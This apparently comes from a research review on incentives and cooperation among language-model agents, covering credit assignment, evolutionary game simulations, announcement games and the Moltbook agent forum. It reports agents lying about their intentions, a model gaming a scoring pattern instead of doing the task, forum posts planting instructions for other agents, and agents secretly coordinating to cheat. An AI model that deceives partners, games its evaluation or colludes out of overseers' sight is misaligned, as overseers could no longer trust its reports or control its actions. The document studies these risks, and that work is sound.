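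Malenfant tested 18 models. At a cost of 0.10, both agents chose correctly in all games with GPT-5.6 Sol, 78% with Claude Opus 4.8, 22% with Muse Spark 1.1 and none with Fable 5. The best of the 14 open-weight models reached 27%, and eight never succeeded. Some failures had causes other than free-riding. Mistral NeMo followed the required format only 7% of the time, and some models investigated often but failed to pass on what they learned.

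### What a different contract can change

Malenfant then varied how the two agents split the team reward, which totals 1 point. An agent that investigates pays the cost and gives up the 0.35 points for the other question, so investigating pays only if

agent's share of the team reward > 0.35 + cost of investigating

If investigating subtracts 0.10 from an agent's earnings, each agent needs a share above 45% to investigate, so an equal split works. If it subtracts 0.20, the required share rises above 55%, which both agents cannot have at once, even though each would earn 0.45 instead of 0.35 if both investigated. This is an example of Holmström's general result that when effort is hidden and the shares must add up to the whole reward, usually no division leads everyone to make the efficient effort. The team also needs another mechanism, such as monitoring or penalties.

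To test how models respond to the contract, Malenfant paired them with a scripted partner that always investigated. GPT-5.6 Sol never investigated in 405 decisions where doing so would earn it 0.05 points less than answering the question, and always investigated when it would earn 0.05 more. Nemotron-3 Ultra was almost as consistent. Fable 5 investigated 98% of the time when this lowered its own reward, although it had understood the payoffs perfectly. Its explanations sometimes mentioned protecting the partner from an unsafe choice. But its generosity depended heavily on the setting, since it had investigated in only 27% of its opportunities in the full game.

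These models had read the payoff rules but had not been trained on them. Malenfant also ran GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its past games and scores, then rewrites its own instructions. Muse Spark's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of opportunities in which it investigated fell from 51% to almost zero. The most attractive option in these games was always the unsafe one, and Muse had learned to avoid it without investigating. When Malenfant removed this pattern, Muse's success rate with the same instructions fell to 12.5%, and when the least attractive option was the unsafe one, it fell to zero. A high team score therefore doesn't show that the members are doing their jobs.

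Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, checks what each investigation contributes. It creates versions of a game that look identical but have different unsafe options, then replays them with and without the investigation. An investigation gets credit only if it beats the best alternative in every version. With instructions developed this way, Muse investigated every time and succeeded in every game under all three patterns.

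CREDIT requires four versions of every two-agent game and a designer who can change the hidden facts and replay everything, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible in real work. CREDIT can also cause the opposite problem, agents that investigate when they don't need to. When the least attractive option was the unsafe one, choosing the most attractive one was correct, but Muse kept investigating even though investigating beat the best alternative in only 7% of cases.

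### Paying agents for what they add

A simpler check is to see how the team does without a given agent. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs in which a thinker writes out its reasoning and a solver gives the final answer. The solver also answers each problem alone. The thinker's credit is the team's result minus the solver's solo result, so the thinker gets no credit if the solver would have been right anyway.

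The table compares accuracy, in percent, with a shared reward and with this individual credit on two sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, individual | AMC23, shared | AMC23, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
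| Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

The gains on MATH500 are consistent but small. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the larger swings there are less reliable. Individual credit also used more computation, because the solver had to answer every problem twice. The method can't credit the solver in the same way, since there is no final answer without the solver.

This kind of credit reduces noise but doesn't change the thinker's best strategy, because the thinker can't affect the solver's solo result, which is what gets subtracted. Li and colleagues prove this under certain assumptions. In the two-agent example at the start of the section, working still adds only 0.1 to an agent's average reward, less than the 0.15 the agent loses by working. The method can therefore help with a poor training signal, but not with strict free-riding.

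Shapley credit, a rule from game theory, does change the incentive. It gives each agent the average of what it adds over every order in which the team could assemble. In the same example, the first agent to join raises the chance of success by 0.7 and the second by 0.1, so two working agents get 0.4 each, while an idle agent gets nothing. An agent now gains by working when the effort takes 0.15 off its reward. But it would also gain if the effort took off 0.3, even though the second worker adds only 0.1 to the team's chance of success, so Shapley credit can reward wasteful duplication.

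*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) gives an example with three agents. Two report the same true finding, and the third makes only false claims. A team reward rewards all three equally. Rewarding each agent for its own success gives both finders full credit for the same discovery. Shapley credit splits that credit between them and counts each false claim against the agent that made it.

The exact calculation requires the result for every possible subset of the team, which means 1,024 subsets for ten agents. It takes much less computation in special cases, such as the one in *ShapE-GRPO* (2026), where one model proposes several answers and the wrong ones share the reward earned by the right ones. *ShapE-GRPO* calls this free-riding, but the answers are not agents and have nothing to gain, so it is another case of a poor training signal.

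Credit given to an agent as a whole may still not show which of its messages helped. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes a method that replaces a particular message with alternatives and reruns the team from that point. This assigns credit more precisely, but long conversations need many extra runs.

The option that needs the least compute is to have the agents rate themselves and each other. Another of Li and colleagues' methods does this with the thinker and solver, and uses the ratings to slightly adjust a reward that still depends mainly on the final answer. An agent with a higher rating gets more credit when the team is right and more blame when the team is wrong, which limits what an agent can gain by overrating itself. The method did not consistently improve accuracy over an ordinary shared reward.

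## Groups of deployed agents: mixed models, shared resources and open platforms

Deployed language-model agents usually don't change in response to the agents they meet, unlike the agents in most of the earlier cases. One company trains an agent, someone else gives it instructions and tools, and it meets agents that were trained by other companies and work for other people. If it does badly, nobody retrains it right away, but its owner may rewrite its instructions or switch to a model that seems to work better for others. Selection therefore acts through which models and instructions people keep using.

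This kind of selection is slow and coarse. A shop may take months to notice that its purchasing agent overpays, and switching models changes everything the agent does, not just its bargaining. Until the shop switches, the agent remains vulnerable to any trick that works on it, including those an exploiter learned by training against a frozen copy.

### Copying the assistants that do well

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated users who copy one another's choice of assistant. They asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to describe a strategy for a game in words and then turn it into a program. Half the requests were for "Collective" strategies that serve the group, and half for "Selfish" ones that serve the agent. The resulting 9,216 programs could play in large groups without further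 model calls, and a person could read each one before using it.

The programs played three games of 20 rounds. They could not communicate, and saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

- In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 point or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all the players.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half of the players give up 1 point each. Otherwise nobody receives them.
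- In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that grows back. It recovers fully if everyone shows restraint, but a single round in which everyone harvests intensively destroys it for good.

The population had 512 simulated users, each with a model and an attitude. After playing, each user compared scores with a random other user and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was

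1 / (1 + e^(own score − other's score))

with scores between 0 and 1. A user therefore copied an equally successful user half the time, and even a user with the worst possible score copied one with the best only 73% of the time. Copying did not transfer the exact program, because people rarely know what strategy someone else's assistant follows.

The table shows the populations after about 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total score and 100% at the highest.

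| | Groups of 4: Collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: Collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Large groups make free-riding more tempting. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Cooperators are also more likely to meet mainly one another in small groups. If half of the users are Collective, about one in 16 groups of four contains only Collective agents, and other users copy the members of these groups because they do so well. A group of 64 almost never contains only Collective agents by chance.

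The Selfish agents that took over the large groups did well while cooperators were common, but they did not end up rich because they had few cooperators left to exploit. The same happened to the extortioners in the prisoner's dilemma.

The choice of model also mattered, but no model was best in every game. GPT's Selfish strategies made up 65% of the final population in the public goods game with groups of 64, and 80% in the collective risk game. Gemini's strategies kept welfare in the public goods game fairly high even when every player was Selfish. But in the common pool game, even an all-Collective group of 64 Gemini agents reached only half of the possible welfare.

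These results are better evidence of the direction in which imitation pushes a population than of how quickly a real population would change. The models were small and used little reasoning, and the simulated users had no brand loyalty or switching costs. The final mixtures also depended on how strongly users favoured successful setups, although larger groups carried more risk throughout. Earlier work by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) on cultural evolution among language models used small populations and two-player games, where agents can more easily rely on reputation.

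### Agents that read each other's programs

Agents might avoid being exploited if they could inspect one another's strategies before playing. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this with Kimi K2. Each agent wrote a program that could read its opponent's program, watched the two programs play ten rounds, then rewrote its own. The agents repeated this cycle ten times per match. All of them tried to earn as much as possible, but one type was told to avoid deception and exploitation, another was told to deceive where that helped, and a third was given no further instructions.

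The researchers averaged the payoffs for each pairing of types and calculated how a large population would evolve. In this calculation, a type with share x of the population grows at the rate

x × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff)

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an entirely cooperative population and an entirely deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of that player's colour. In this game, the agents with no further instructions completely replaced both the cooperative and deceptive types.

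Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation survived in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to write as a program, whereas in the Coin Game agents must also plan their movements. The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often but did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game.

The experiment used one model and two players at a time, and evolution was calculated from average payoffs, so no agent adapted to a changing population. Real agents would also seldom see each other's complete code. Even with full access to the code, the best model in a separate test correctly predicted only 88% of the time whether a program would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated.

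### One model among four others

Agents that can't read each other's code may still announce what they intend to do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five for ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do in a non-binding statement, and then chose an action.

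The biggest differences appeared in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners split a bill equally. The payoffs fit a rule in which each diner who orders the expensive meal earns 8 − 1.2e points and each who orders the cheap meal earns 3 − 1.2e, where e is the number of diners who order the expensive meal. Switching to the expensive meal therefore gains a diner 3.8 points and lowers each other diner's payoff by 1.2. If all five order the expensive meal, each earns 2 points, compared with 3 if they all order the cheap one.

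| Group | Average for the single agent | Average for each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Claude, four GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the other four agents always ordered the expensive meal, these averages imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT agents and 52% with Claude agents. The GPT agents earned more with Llama in the group than the 2.00 they earned in an all-GPT group, so part of their earnings came from Llama ordering the cheap meal.

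Llama did worst in mixed groups, but testing each model separately would have made it look the best. Five Llama agents playing together earned 2.99 each by nearly always ordering the cheap meal.

Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated announcements as commitments while the other models treated them as non-binding. Consistent with this, Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, earning 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. But Llama rarely kept to its own announcements. In the all-Llama groups, it usually announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. The researchers have not yet tested whether telling the models what announcements mean would remove the gap.

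The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. They were smaller in the other games, at most 0.45 in the public goods game, and mixing Claude with GPT produced no gap in the Diner's Dilemma. The agents were told to maximise their own outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show how the same models would treat each other under more cooperative instructions.

### One uncooperative agent in a shared fishery

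When agents share a resource that can run out, one of them can ruin it for everybody, whereas a bad round in the Diner's Dilemma does not damage the next one. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) ran games of up to 12 rounds in which four agents negotiated over a resource such as a fishery and then decided how much to take. In some groups, they gave one agent a plan for behaving uncooperatively, such as by taking too much, making threats or panic buying. A language model revised the plan after each round.

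The table shows how many rounds the resource lasted on average:

| Model | All four cooperative | One uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Cooperative groups were perfectly stable only with the two GPT models, although the paper's abstract describes cooperative groups in general that way. Mistral 7B groups exhausted the resource in the first round with or without an uncooperative agent.

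Open greed and grabbing resources early caused the fastest collapses. Groups lasted longer when the uncooperative agent lied about its intentions, and longest when it only punished others for taking too much. The main results average the catch over all the agents, so they don't show how much the uncooperative agent gained. The experiment is also a severe test, because one agent in four was uncooperative and followed a plan tailored to the group. Kulshreshtha and colleagues did not try any remedies.

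### Crawlers that overload their hosts

The clearest parasites among deployed systems are crawlers, programs that automatically download web pages to collect training data for language models. Small sites that host open-source code are attractive targets, and they pay for the computing power the crawlers use. According to Willis and colleagues, crawlers competing for data have accidentally taken some of these sites down.

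Much of the evidence comes from individual reports by people who run affected sites, not from measurements across many sites. De Vries quotes Drew DeVault, founder of the code-hosting service SourceHut, who described spending between 20% and 100% of his working time on the problem in any given week. Ryabitsev-Prime, who works on the infrastructure behind the Linux kernel, supported this account and reported trying to deal with bots almost all the time.

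A crawler strictly depends on its host site, since it would have nothing to collect if the site closed. SourceHut (2026) also argues that the resulting models give little back to the open-source community. This relationship can arise without anyone training a crawler against a site. People decide how often the crawlers visit, and each company gains the data while the site's operators pay most of the cost.

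### Moltbook

Agents can also exploit each other directly on platforms where they meet. The best-documented of these platforms is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, software that can let an agent read its owner's files, install add-ons and run commands. A message on the forum could therefore cause harm outside it.

10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first 17 days. The model flagged 18.28% as harmful, but it labeled most of these manipulative, a category that the researchers say may be too broad. Only 1.48% were malicious, which includes scams, attempts to steal passwords or keys, and instructions planted for other agents to follow. A security expert reviewed the malicious posts.

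*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used pattern matching on posts and comments over nine days and flagged about 4% as attacks. Of the replies to attacks, 7.5% were defensive, 4.9% went along with the attack and 17% discussed it as philosophy. A reply that goes along with an attack does not prove that the agent carried it out, and 10a Labs did not measure whether any agents were compromised either. Both studies therefore show how much hostile material agents encountered, but not how much damage it did.

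In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied 1.3 million of the forum's posts up to March 9. They found access keys that agents had posted publicly, and discussions of how to attack other systems.

### How much of it was the agents' own doing

People were behind much of this activity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) looked for human influence by measuring how regularly each agent posted. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, and repeated prompting by a person should make those intervals less regular. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous and 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human influence. The rest were unclear.

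The method is indirect, since an agent might post irregularly for other reasons. Li checked it against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. But the paper says in one passage that human-run agents returned first and in another that scheduled agents did, which makes the check less convincing.

The evidence of coordination is stronger. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments collected, nearly all of them on one day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which suggests a script. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 13.7% of agents, probably because the same people owned them. One operation posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names.

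This also affects how to read the finding in *Agents in the Wild* that attack posts scored six times as high as normal ones. Four posts received more than half of all the points given to attacks, and three of the four came from accounts in Li's group of heavy commenters. The scores may therefore reflect one operator's manipulation of the forum more than what the agents found persuasive.

Most of the documented scams and floods on Moltbook thus involved people using agents as tools. The agents contributed by being numerous, fast and often willing to read instructions from strangers. An attack could also spread further if many of them shared a weakness, as the Go programs did with the ring trick. By contrast, *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents began messaging one another during a test and organised cheating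 that nobody had asked for.

### Repeated dealings and reputation

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the dangers of interacting agents into conflict, collusion and failures to coordinate, and notes that developers mostly test their systems in isolation. Researchers have since tried several protections, mostly in small games.

The simplest defence against exploitation is to have the same agents deal with each other repeatedly, so that an agent that cheats now loses cooperation later. This works only if the agents don't know which round is the last, because an agent has nothing to lose by cheating then. *CoopEval* (2026) compares repetition with three other arrangements, in which agents can see each other's past behaviour, hand their decisions to a mediator whose plan is public, or sign contracts that share the gains with whoever gives something up to cooperate.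 The agents themselves propose and vote on the terms for mediators and contracts. According to Shi and colleagues, *CoopEval* found that cooperation from repetition weakens when partners vary, as they do on an open platform.

Reputation is meant to solve this by letting an agent's record follow it to new partners. Some evidence suggests that it helps. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had agents build up industry and military forces and attack one another to seize industry, in a shared environment they could exhaust. The agents depleted it less when they could see how much was left and whether their neighbours had kept to earlier announcements. Some agents deceived others even without permission to lie.

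However, an agent that keeps its promises may still treat others unfairly. The agents in *When Agents Lie* rated each other's trustworthiness after every round, yet Llama kept losing. In the mixed groups of Claude and GPT agents, trust rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5 because the agents started announcing their orders truthfully, although they all kept ordering the expensive meal.

### Identity and rate limits

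Reputation also requires identities that are hard to replace. According to Li, security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, or 88 agents per account. An owner with that many agents can switch to another when one gets a bad reputation. The database was also unprotected, and reporters at 404 Media found that anyone could post as any agent.

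In early February, Moltbook added a test to check that posts came from agents, but 10a Labs found that people could get round it by hand or with a language model. Making everyone log in again after the shutdown did not keep out advertisers either. Promotional content rose from 21% of posts on the busiest day before the shutdown to 28% afterwards. Li's explanation is that people with something to sell were the most motivated to return.

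Posting rate limits address flooding more directly. Moltbook had none at first, and two spam campaigns, probably run by one operator, reached about 5,000 posts in a minute. In the abstract, Li credits platform intervention with reducing the four heavy commenters' share from 32.1% to 0.5%, but the body of the paper reports only that these accounts stopped and that others partly replaced them. This is weak evidence that intervention worked.

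One of the replacements posted 6,705 comments, most often three seconds apart. Li thinks this spacing may reflect a script working under a rate limit. At that pace, a single account could post 28,800 comments a day. A limit low enough to matter would have to apply to each owner rather than each agent, which again requires knowing who owns each agent.

Code hosts have a similar problem with crawlers that use many addresses. *You cannot have our user's data* (DeVault, 2025) describes how SourceHut put Anubis in front of parts of its service. Anubis makes a visitor's browser do a small calculation before it can load a page. One reader hardly notices this, but the computation adds up for anyone downloading millions of pages. SourceHut's terms already restricted automated collection to purposes such as archiving and open-access research, but the terms alone had not kept the crawlers away.

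### Testing models in mixed groups

Developers can look for some of these problems before release. Willis and colleagues propose filling groups with different proportions of a model's Collective and Selfish strategies and measuring how quickly welfare falls. In the public goods game, Claude and GPT groups did well until the Collective share dropped to around 40%, then collapsed. Because this test uses only one model, it would miss gaps between models, such as the one between Llama and the Claude and GPT agents in its group. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend testing the combinations of models that will work together.

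The number of groups to test grows quickly with the number of models. Three models can form 21 different groups of five, but 20 models can form 42,504, before anyone varies the instructions or the order in which agents speak. A company that chooses all the agents in its own system can test that one group, but the operator of an open platform has no fixed group to test, because the mixture changes whenever someone joins, leaves or switches to a new model.
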